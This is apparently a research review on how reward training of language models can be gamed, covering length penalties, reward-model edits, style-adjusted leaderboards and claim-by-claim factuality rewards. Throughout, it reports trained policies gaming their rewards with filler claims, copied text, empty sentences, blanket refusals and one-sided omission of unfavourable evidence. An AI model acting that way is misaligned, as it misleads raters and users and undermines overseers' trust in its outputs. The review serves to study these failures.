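Paid raters differ from the people in these experiments in some ways that could make them easier to sway and others that could make them harder to sway. The participants were deciding what they believed, in a live conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. Raters decide whether an answer is good, often with a checklist and sometimes with a search engine. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes a task somewhat closer to rating.

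In that 2026 experiment, people answer science, logic and probability questions that have objectively correct answers, both before and after an AI argues for an assigned side. If participants also scored the AI's rewritten arguments, the experiment would measure what a developer needs to know.

The experiments probably overstate the danger of false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. But participants had little chance to look anything up while a model sent them 300 words at a time. A rater told to use a search engine should catch many of those errors.

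Omissions may mislead raters more than they mislead the public. Someone with opinions about immigration has usually heard the other side's arguments, while a rater judging an answer about an obscure plant extract may know nothing beyond the answer itself. A checklist helps only if it includes the right questions. If raters check whether an answer supports its conclusion with specific evidence, the one-sided migraine answer gets full marks and a high density of claims is rewarded. Checking whether the answer reports the evidence against its conclusion at least prompts raters to look for such evidence.

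The effect sizes don't carry over directly to raters either. Raters often judge a single answer, and a single message persuades less than a conversation. In the political experiments, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, and in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's second study, one tailored message had an estimated 79%. Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections, but it doesn't matter for training because raters give their scores straight away. Even a small effect can matter in training, which amplifies slight preferences among raters.

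Comparing two answers side by side gives raters some protection that the participants lacked. If one answer reports all five migraine trials and the other only the two favourable ones, the rater can see from the first what the second left out. But both answers usually come from the policy being trained. If one-sided answers win often enough early on, complete answers become rarer, and in more and more pairs both answers will leave out the large trials.

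## Evidence from removing style from rewards and rankings

The persuasion experiments measured what sways people, but none of them removed style from a reward and trained a model on what remained. Lamparth and colleagues partly did this by training a small model with and without a length penalty, then looking for other changes in its answers. Length is only one feature of style, and the ratings came from a reward model rather than people, but the experiment shows how a policy responds when one feature of style is no longer rewarded.

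### A length penalty in training

They trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the scores. The length penalty was again λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each.

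They then gave each trained model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and a sycophancy test in which a user challenges the model's answer. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
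| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
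| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were within the margin of error. At λ = 8, the policy was clearly worse at trivia, though the wide interval suggests that the four runs differed a good deal. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change reliably.

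Lamparth and colleagues classify the λ = 8 result as harmful bias substitution. In their account, a length penalty discourages hedging because it adds words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the optimization pressure shifted from length to confidence.

### What a rewrite would have removed

The numbers fit that account less well than they seem to. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with λ at 8. Only 0.04 of that increase came from higher confidence, and the other 0.15 came from lower accuracy.

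The rise in confidence is a change in presentation. It refers to a probability that the model states on request, and a strict rewriter that allows only declarative facts would delete such a number along with the hedges. Raters could not then reward it. So the experiment shows pressure moving from one feature of presentation to another, and a full style-neutral protocol would have blocked both. (A developer who lets the rewriter keep honest hedges, for the sake of medical answers, would leave the route through confidence open.)

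The fall in accuracy is the result here that comes closest to a change in content, since a wrong answer to a trivia question is still wrong after a faithful rewrite. Its cause is unclear, but the penalty may have done more than cancel a bias toward length. In a separate test, the reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same question. Unpenalized training lengthened answers by just 12 tokens, though a 256-token limit left little room for growth. With λ at 8, shortening an answer by 34 tokens added 2.7 points to its reward. The researchers used fixed values of λ and did not match them to the reward model's reliance on length, so the larger penalty may have rewarded brevity outright. If so, overcorrection caused the fall in accuracy, and a value of λ below 4 might have avoided it.

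Refusals are another possibility, since they also survive rewriting, though they are hardly a form of persuasion. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalized policy declined to answer more often, but they think it unlikely. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three other models. GPT-4's preference for the trained models still declined late in training, and the answers had drifted into over-cautious refusals.

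The results don't show that the wrong answers were more convincing than the right ones. One could test this by rewriting both policies' answers in neutral prose, having raters score them, and checking whether the less accurate policy scores at least as high as the other.

The reward model did have a weakness that content persuasion could exploit. In an independent audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger language model's ratings. For 10 of the 17 attributes tested, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with the attribute, while the stronger model rated them lower. One was triple spaces between words, which any rewriter would remove. Two others were a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details, both of which a faithful rewrite would preserve.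 The length-penalty experiment did not track invented details, so it can't show whether optimization increased them.

### Removing several features at once

If pressure moves from one feature to the next, a developer could try removing several together. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, do this by editing the last step of a reward model, which multiplies the model's internal representation of an answer by a list of weights w. For each attribute they estimate the direction C in which the representation varies with that attribute, then change the weights to

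w′ = w − η · (w·C / C·C) · C

With η at 1, the new weights remove that direction's effect entirely. The method sets η separately for each attribute and limits how much an edit may reduce accuracy on held-out comparisons. For each new dataset, it combines up to four edits from a list that includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

They then trained two policies with GRPO, one of them the same Llama model that Lamparth and colleagues used. Its answers averaged 318 words under the original reward model and 291 under the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model acting as judge, rated its sycophancy at 0.11 under the original reward model and 0.03 under the edited one, and its quality at 4.02 and 4.01 out of 10. For the other policy, Qwen3-4B, switching from the original to the edited reward model reduced average answer length from 331 words to 285 and raised rated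 quality from 4.29 to 4.53.

This counts against the idea that suppressing style always moves the damage somewhere else. It also fits the interpretation that the penalty in the length-penalty experiment overcorrected, because the edit weakens an existing preference instead of adding an opposite one. But the main training results cover rated quality, verbosity and sycophancy, and don't separately measure factual accuracy, which the length penalty harmed. The judge would also have trouble noticing omissions.

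The reward left after such an edit can be rather uninformative. Liu and colleagues built a test from human votes in which style conflicts with the voters' choice. On average, the five original reward models agreed with the voters 33% of the time and the edited ones 51% of the time, which is roughly chance. These pairs are deliberately difficult, but on pairs like them, strong optimization against the edited reward would no longer favour style and would get very little guidance toward the responses people prefer.

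### Two corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a curve of score against length over many answers and subtracts it from the score. *One Bias After Another* (2026), by Fein, Lamparth and others, removes the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones. Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, with and without each correction, by using each to pick the best of 64 answers per question from a small Llama model. The KL divergence is about 3.2, so this is moderate optimization pressure.

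The calibration succeeded by its own measure. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to general questions. But it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same question, which are the only answers that best-of-n sampling compares.

The two figures can differ because questions vary in both their typical answer length and their typical score. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to all answers about medicine, which happen to be long, and low scores to all answers about arithmetic, which happen to be short. Scores then rise with length across the whole collection, even if length does not affect the score on any single question. A correction fitted to the whole collection would penalize the longer of two medical answers even though its length had not raised its score.

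The calibrated choices won 48.2% to 51.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected choices, and significantly less than half for two of the five reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, calibration lowered one reward model's accuracy by 3.6 points. The other correction's choices won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the fifth. These effects are mostly small. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other features of the chosen answers, so the losses could reflect either overcorrection or substitution.

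### Thirty methods and no certified success

Their survey covers 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from the re-test above. Twelve report better answers from the optimized policy but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the effect on quality. None reported what Lamparth and colleagues' theorem requires to certify success, and none measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

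That is a demanding standard, and several of the twelve methods may well work as claimed even if they don't meet it. Most of these researchers had no reason to measure a whole set of features they weren't trying to change.

Bu and colleagues (2025) tested one of the methods that failed, which balances the preference data so that long answers no longer win more often. With GPT-4o as judge, the resulting policy lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before this training. The method also more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Answers shortened by more than a third probably omit some content, but these figures don't show whether the omissions were slanted.

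Lamparth and colleagues' theorem shows that fixed test sets can mislead. Wen and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how much. They trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark predicted how well the policies turned out, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Checking only the benchmark is therefore better than checking nothing, but it leaves a developer with a good chance of picking the wrong correction.

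### Rewriting and judges' preference for their own answers

Rewriting changes the answer the judge sees, rather than the score, as penalties and edits do. The best evidence on rewriting here comes from judging alone, without any training. *Beyond the Surface* measured how much higher a win rate a model gives its own answers than a panel of three other models gives them. DeepSeek-V3, which was not in any of the pairs being compared, then rewrote both sides' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous.

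Rewriting removed between 30% and 61% of the excess preference in each reported case. Besides the drop already described for Llama-3.1-8B, the excess fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points for a small Qwen model and from 2.0 to 1.2 for a large one.

The rest does not necessarily come from content, because rewritten answers can keep many of their original words. The check that rewriting preserved meaning was also coarse, since it compared numerical representations of whole answers on a plot, where a dropped hedge or a missing trial would hardly show. The panel that defines the "correct" win rate agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 questions.

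The remaining preference, whatever its source, would matter if the same judge supplied a training reward. On an evenly matched pair, the 7.2 points left for Llama-3.1-8B correspond to a reward gap of about 0.29, similar to the formatting gap in the first section's example of amplification.

### Style control on voting leaderboards

Public leaderboards offer far more data on what people reward once style is accounted for. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. Their adjustment follows the one on Chatbot Arena:

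P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · Δ_f)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and β is the strength of each model. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in feature f, measured in standard deviations, and γ_f is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by β.

Of five formatting features, bold type had the strongest association with votes. Each extra standard deviation of bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, or about 30 points on a rating scale where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds. In a slightly different version of the statistical model, the increase was 22% overall and 36% for questions about health. On the live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, turning on the adjustment for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

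If votes with style removed measured substance, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven sets of benchmark results, using rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
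| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the agreement in all seven rows. Every confidence interval for the change included zero, and the rows are not independent tests, so this isn't evidence that the adjustment does harm, but the expected improvement did not appear. One possible reason is that better models format more. A model's average use of formatting correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating, and if some of that correlation reflects clearer answers, the adjustment removes quality along with bias. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that their data cannot separate quality from bias and recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

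Capability benchmarks are also a poor guide to whether a model's answers are slanted. A model could do very well on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and still answer a question about migraine without mentioning the trials that contradict its conclusion.

The list of style features has tended to grow with further research. After LMArena analyzed emoji and emotional tone, Zilinskas and colleagues added seven measures of language. One of them, the variety of words within a 50-word window, was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold type in the same statistical model. When the adjustment included length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. However, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a new voting site set up in the autumn of 2026, adjusted only for length, headers, lists and bold type.

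Variety of vocabulary is hard to classify as either style or content. It may partly reflect technical terms and specific detail, much of which would remain after a rewrite that keeps every fact. Its association with votes was also only slightly weaker in longer conversations. In the full model, bold type went with 15.8% higher odds when people voted after a single turn and 3.1% when they voted after several, while the figures for vocabulary were 16.2% and 13.7%. Perhaps people stop noticing bold type sooner than they stop responding to wording. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

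### Why a ranking adjustment is not a training reward

Adjusting a leaderboard for style recalculates the ranking from votes on existing answers and leaves those answers unchanged. Subtracting the same style terms from a training reward changes the answers the model learns to give, and training then reinforces behavior that the formula wrongly rewards.

On Compar:IA, for example, one standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning over all votes, but 44.6% among answers shorter than the median and 6.3% among longer ones. A single length coefficient is wrong for both groups, though in a ranking such errors partly average out over each model's many votes. In training, a policy that began with short answers would gain more by lengthening them than the correction took away, and it would keep lengthening them until they were long enough for the correction to offset the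 gain.

Coefficients can also go out of date when the models change. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same starting point, and visitors voted on the results. Each agent then received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model and had three days to improve the model. Between the first and second rounds of voting, the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39 and the one for bold type fell from 0.22 to about zero. The confidence intervals overlap and the questions differed, so chance may account for some of this. Still, a reward that used the first set of coefficients would have undercorrected for length if the second set was right.

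In the same experiment, eight of the ten models improved their style-adjusted rating relative to a reference model from NVIDIA after training on votes. The median gain across all ten was 28 points. Benchmark scores barely changed, and their changes had no clear relation to the changes in rating (the correlation was −0.19, and with ten models it would need to be about 0.65 in either direction to rule out chance).

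Voters saw the answers with their style intact, and the agents could also use other data, so this was not a test of style-neutral rating. Still, the gains don't seem to come only from the measured style features. The model trained by the agent Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. Another, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained 172 points as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and people very likely found the longer answers more useful than the earlier one-line replies. Some of the improvement may therefore be real usefulness that benchmarks miss, and some may be better persuasion, but there is no way to tell from the votes how much each contributed.

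## Training on claim-by-claim factuality scores

A claim-by-claim score does not depend on voters' preferences, so a policy trained on it gains nothing from being likeable. Several groups have trained models on such scores, and much of what they found is predictable from simple arithmetic.

### When an extra claim raises the score

Chen and colleagues, who first released their work in August 2025 and revised it in 2026, built their reward around

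S/(T + 1)

where T is the number of claims that VERISCORE extracts from an answer and S is the number it finds supported. This is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims.

Suppose the policy adds a claim that has a probability p of passing the check. The expected score changes from S/(T + 1) to (S + p)/(T + 2), which is an increase if

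(S + p)(T + 1) > S(T + 2)

and this simplifies to

p > S/(T + 1)

Adding a claim raises the expected score exactly when the claim's chance of passing exceeds the answer's current score, and removing a claim raises it when that chance is below the current score.

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected score only if the claim's chance of passing the check is higher than the current score. That chance can be well below the chance that the claim is true. If a search engine finds the report of a small migraine trial only 60% of the time, a policy whose answer already scores 0.7 will score higher on average if it leaves the trial out, and higher still if it adds that migraine is a common condition. An honest "I don't know" contains no claims and scores zero, so a policy with no information about a subject can raise its score with true statements about almost anything else.

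If an answer makes ten claims, and the search results support eight and contradict two, it scores 8/11, or 0.727, because the denominator is the number of claims plus one. Adding five filler claims that all pass raises the score to 13/16, or 0.813, almost as much as correcting one of the two errors, which raises it to 0.818. Adding an unverifiable specific, like the invented clinic's 68%, lowers the score to 8/12, or 0.667, if inconclusive claims count as unsupported, and leaves it at 0.727 if they are excluded. Replacing an unfavourable trial with an equally well-documented favourable one doesn't change the score.

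Researchers have also tried other ways of counting. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a score that accepts every claim the evidence doesn't contradict. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, average claim scores that run from +1 for fully supported through 0 for neutral to −1 for contradicted. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds up the correct claims and subtracts a fixed penalty ε for every claim made, so adding a claim raises the expected score when its chance of being correct exceeds ε, regardless of the rest of the answer. The table applies these rules to the ten-claim answer, with ε set to 0.5. The first three rows all include the extra 1 in the denominator so that they can be compared.

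| Scoring rule | Original answer | With five filler claims | With one unverifiable specific | With an unfavourable truth swapped for a favourable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share supported, inconclusive counts as unsupported | 0.727 | 0.813 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| Share supported, inconclusive left out | 0.727 | 0.813 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Share not contradicted | 0.727 | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Average of signed scores | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.545 | 0.600 |
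| Correct claims minus 0.5 per claim | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Rules that give an inconclusive claim no credit but still include it in the total stop a model from raising its score with unverifiable specifics. (The last row assumes that an unconfirmed claim counts as incorrect.) None of the five rules stops it from doing so with filler, selective truth or misleading order. The second and third rules also need a checker that can tell missing evidence from contrary evidence, and *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that a naive judge confuses the two unless its instructions explain the difference.

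Penalizing inconclusive claims discourages unverifiable specifics, but it also discourages sentences that connect facts. Song and colleagues found two reasons why annotators could not settle a claim. Some claims were too general, such as one about "a systematic review" that never named the review. For others, the search results did not mention part of the claim or did not establish the connection between its parts. The penalty therefore also discourages honest explanations of why the small migraine trials and the large ones disagree.

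FARCA's signed average is also only part of its training signal. Xie and colleagues adjust the update for each stretch of text separately and trust a verdict less if removing the most relevant evidence hardly changes it. For a neutral claim whose verdict doesn't change at all, their settings keep about 69% of the update that the whole answer earned. An uncheckable claim in an otherwise good response would then still become more probable, as long as the verifier really gives it a neutral score. (The method checks the model's reasoning rather than its final answer, and the experiments did not measure filler or one-sidedness.)

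### What happened when precision was the reward

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned it on the most accurate of its own answers and then applied GRPO with different combinations of three reward terms. The first was S/(T + 1). The second, λ · log(1 + S), rewarded detail. The third was a bonus of μ for any answer that a judge model preferred to the original model's answer, which was meant to keep answers relevant. GPT-4o then compared the trained models with the original one. These are averages over six sets of questions:

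| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
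| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With precision as the only reward, precision rose by 24.7 points. Unsupported claims fell by more than half and supported claims increased, as the threshold implies for a policy that drops risky claims and adds safe ones. The increase in supported claims is larger than it looks because GRPO started from a fine-tuned model that made only 17.5 per answer. Yet GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small reward for detail improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

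Their early answer about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes shows why. The model seemed to have little information about Wildes, so claims about him were unlikely to pass, while nearly any textbook statement about immigration law would.

The relevance bonus lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate to 54.4%, which is more than one might expect from a bonus of 0.1. The bonus discourages filler more in long answers than in short ones, because each filler claim adds less to the precision term of a long answer. In the ten-claim answer above, one filler claim adds 0.023 to that term, so it raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by more than 23 percentage points. But the trained model's answers averaged about 40 claims, 29 of them supported. In an answer like that, a filler claim adds only 0.007, so it stops raising the expected reward once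 it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by 7 points.

A heavy weight on detail brought the problem back, with 44.2 supported claims per answer and a win rate of 45.7%. The weight also encourages riskier claims. With λ at 0.1, adding a claim to the ten-claim answer raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of passing is above 0.65, compared with 0.73 without the detail term. This lower threshold may be why unsupported claims also rose.

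The factual gains are probably at least partly real. Chen and colleagues trained against one implementation of VERISCORE and evaluated with another, so the policy was not simply exploiting the quirks of a single checker. But both versions give credit for claims that are true but irrelevant, and nobody checked the answers by hand. The win rate is also an imprecise measure of relevance, since GPT-4o's choices depend on other qualities too. In the published example, a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York, a model trained with the relevance bonus dropped invented founders and visitor numbers and added the hospital's address. It also included a claim that is true of most old hospitals, that Bellevue had adapted to "the needs of the city and the advancements in medical science".

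A better checker would not have solved this. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) describes a small model trained with a verifier that made no errors, on a task where the best answer cites the fewest features that suffice. The first version of the reward gave more weight to sufficiency and recall than to brevity. During training the reward rose by 0.012, while the share of answers with no surplus features fell from 58% to 33% and the average surplus grew from 0.5 features to 2.0. The remedy was to penalize every surplus feature. That is easy when an exact verifier can identify the surplus features, but much harder for an open question about migraine.

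### Rewarding the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on VERISCORE. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general instructions, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. They found that the model could exploit VERISCORE with correct but irrelevant information and with high-level statements that were trivially true. Rewarding the share of claims not contradicted instead did not help, because the model trained this way also learned to make true statements that were less relevant.

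Their alternative gives the whole answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Filler can't raise the reward under this rule, because an extra claim can only add a risk of contradiction. But the rule doesn't penalize uncheckable claims, so it should let many through. At the rates in Song and colleagues' sample (2.8% of claims contradicted, about 42% inconclusive), an answer with 20 independent claims would have a 57% chance of full reward while containing about eight inconclusive claims.

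In practice, training cut the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of claims that the evaluation did not find supported therefore fell from about 21 to five per biography, so the policy did not fill its answers with uncheckable details, even though the reward would have allowed it. The model may have dropped doubtful claims of every kind because it couldn't predict which of its inventions the documents would contradict. With stronger optimization, it might learn to predict this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training early to protect the model's general abilities, so their result provides little evidence about strong optimization.

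AlpacaEval scores stayed almost level at 53.9, but only because the KL penalty was strong enough. With a weaker penalty, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which are hard to contradict.

### One shortcut replaced by another

Policies can also exploit a factuality score by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, gave models a question and several retrieved passages, and used the share of sentences that the passages support as the reward. A sentence copied from the passages passes almost automatically. In answers from Qwen3.5-9B, sentences that the model had written itself failed the check 3.7 times as often. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the support rates of copied sentences and the model's own, the reward is

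R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

so every sentence copied instead of written raises it. Pham and colleagues trained the model on this reward, first without any safeguard and then with either a KL penalty or a penalty on copying. An "empty" sentence here is one that the checker accepts on the basis of the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward (%) | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match with reference answers (%) |
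|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The last row clearly shows bias substitution. The penalty reduced copying by more than two-thirds, but the policy produced empty sentences and refusals instead, and the answers got worse while the reward stayed above its starting value. Unlike in the length-penalty experiment in the previous section, optimization pressure here moved between features of content, which style-neutral rewriting would preserve. None of these shortcuts is persuasive, though; a reader who gets a refusal, for example, knows that the question is still open.

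Pham and colleagues then gave a sentence credit only if the model wrote it, it added something beyond the question, and the passages supported it. Their training also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so an empty sentence no longer earns credit from good ones around it. They tested four models on five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate among the models' own sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. None of the measured shortcuts increased in any of the 20 combinations, and two judge models rated the answers about as highly as the original models' answers. Human annotators compared 75 pairs of answers from the trained and original models and preferred the trained model's answer in 22 pairs and the original's in 12.

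This is the best evidence here that a claim-level reward can hold up, but only after its designers have found each shortcut. The copying test checks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. Two accurate sentences about the two favourable migraine trials would also earn full credit.

### A reproduction on a smaller budget

Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They first tried to reproduce five training methods, including Chen and colleagues', each in its original setting. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the resulting models on biographies, general fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions.

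No method substantially improved on the untrained model. Two improvements were statistically significant, both after irrelevant claims were removed. In one, a policy had higher precision on biographies because it had learned to answer in about one word. In the other, Chen and colleagues' reward raised the F1 score on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342.

About two-fifths of the long answers contained filler, including the original model's. That makes it hard to blame the reward. Subtracting relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives the amount of filler in an average answer:

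| Model | Filler claims per biography | Filler claims per general answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Trained with Chen and colleagues' reward | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Training reduced filler slightly in one case and increased it slightly in the other. Answers with more filler did receive higher rewards, but that doesn't show that training made filler more common. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model said that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. It received 0.93 on the precision term, the same score as an answer with 13 claims that all pass. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and received 0.84. The relevance bonus, which this run did not include, could have offset these scores by at most 0.1.

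Amatya and colleagues trained too lightly to test whether claim-by-claim rating holds up under strong optimization. They ran Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, and precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one, and they describe the run as a test of a tenth of the training budget rather than of the method. Chen and colleagues' results are better evidence about strong optimization, although they come from the method's inventors and include no human check.

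Some of the other reproductions show the effects of incentives more clearly. One method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining is better whenever p is below two-thirds. In four training runs, the policy learned to decline at least 96% of questions. But the incentive doesn't always lead to widespread refusal. A run with the settings described in the original paper, including a preliminary fine-tuning stage, kept refusals at 0.2%. Another method, FLAME, made a 70-billion-parameter model somewhat more accurate, as the original FLAME paper had reported. But the model won only 37.7% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model, compared with 51.2% in that paper.

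Amatya and colleagues also checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers, and Chen and colleagues' method moved from slightly below the original model to above it. A policy trained against one source of evidence would learn which claims that source covers, and changing the source would then change which claims count as supported.

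Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where their labels matched, they confirmed 97% of VERISCORE's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VERISCORE therefore often rejects claims that the evidence supports, and training on its scores would discourage those claims along with the false ones. The researchers also agreed with only 55% of the automatic relevance check's "irrelevant" labels, so the filler counts above are upper limits and the true amount could be much lower.

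### One-sided selection

These studies measured relevance, detail and refusals, but not whether a policy learned to favour facts from one side of a question. Pham and colleagues came closest by measuring how much of a reference answer each trained model covered. Average coverage fell from 45.0% to 42.0% with the KL penalty and to 31.4% with the copying penalty, but rose to 46.8% with their own method. These figures show that a badly designed factuality reward causes omissions, but not whether the omitted facts tended to support the same conclusion.

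Two other training experiments did find omissions. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a model trained to write records of chest X-rays left out some of 12 standard findings. When the researchers subtracted up to 0.25 from the reward for omissions, every record listed all 12, about two more than the comparison records. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a lie detector often made partial omissions, and a judge that could only answer true or false rated them truthful. This is close to selective truth, although the reward in that experiment was not a claim-by-claim score.

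Training on a claim score could produce a slant without any reward for persuasion if facts on one side are easier to confirm. Suppose the two favourable migraine trials had received wide press coverage and the three larger, unfavourable ones had not. Claims about the favourable trials would then pass the check more often, and a policy would score higher by reporting only those trials. If the coverage were reversed, the same reward would favour the unfavourable trials. Because the slant depends on what the search engine finds, it could differ from topic to topic and cancel out across a benchmark.

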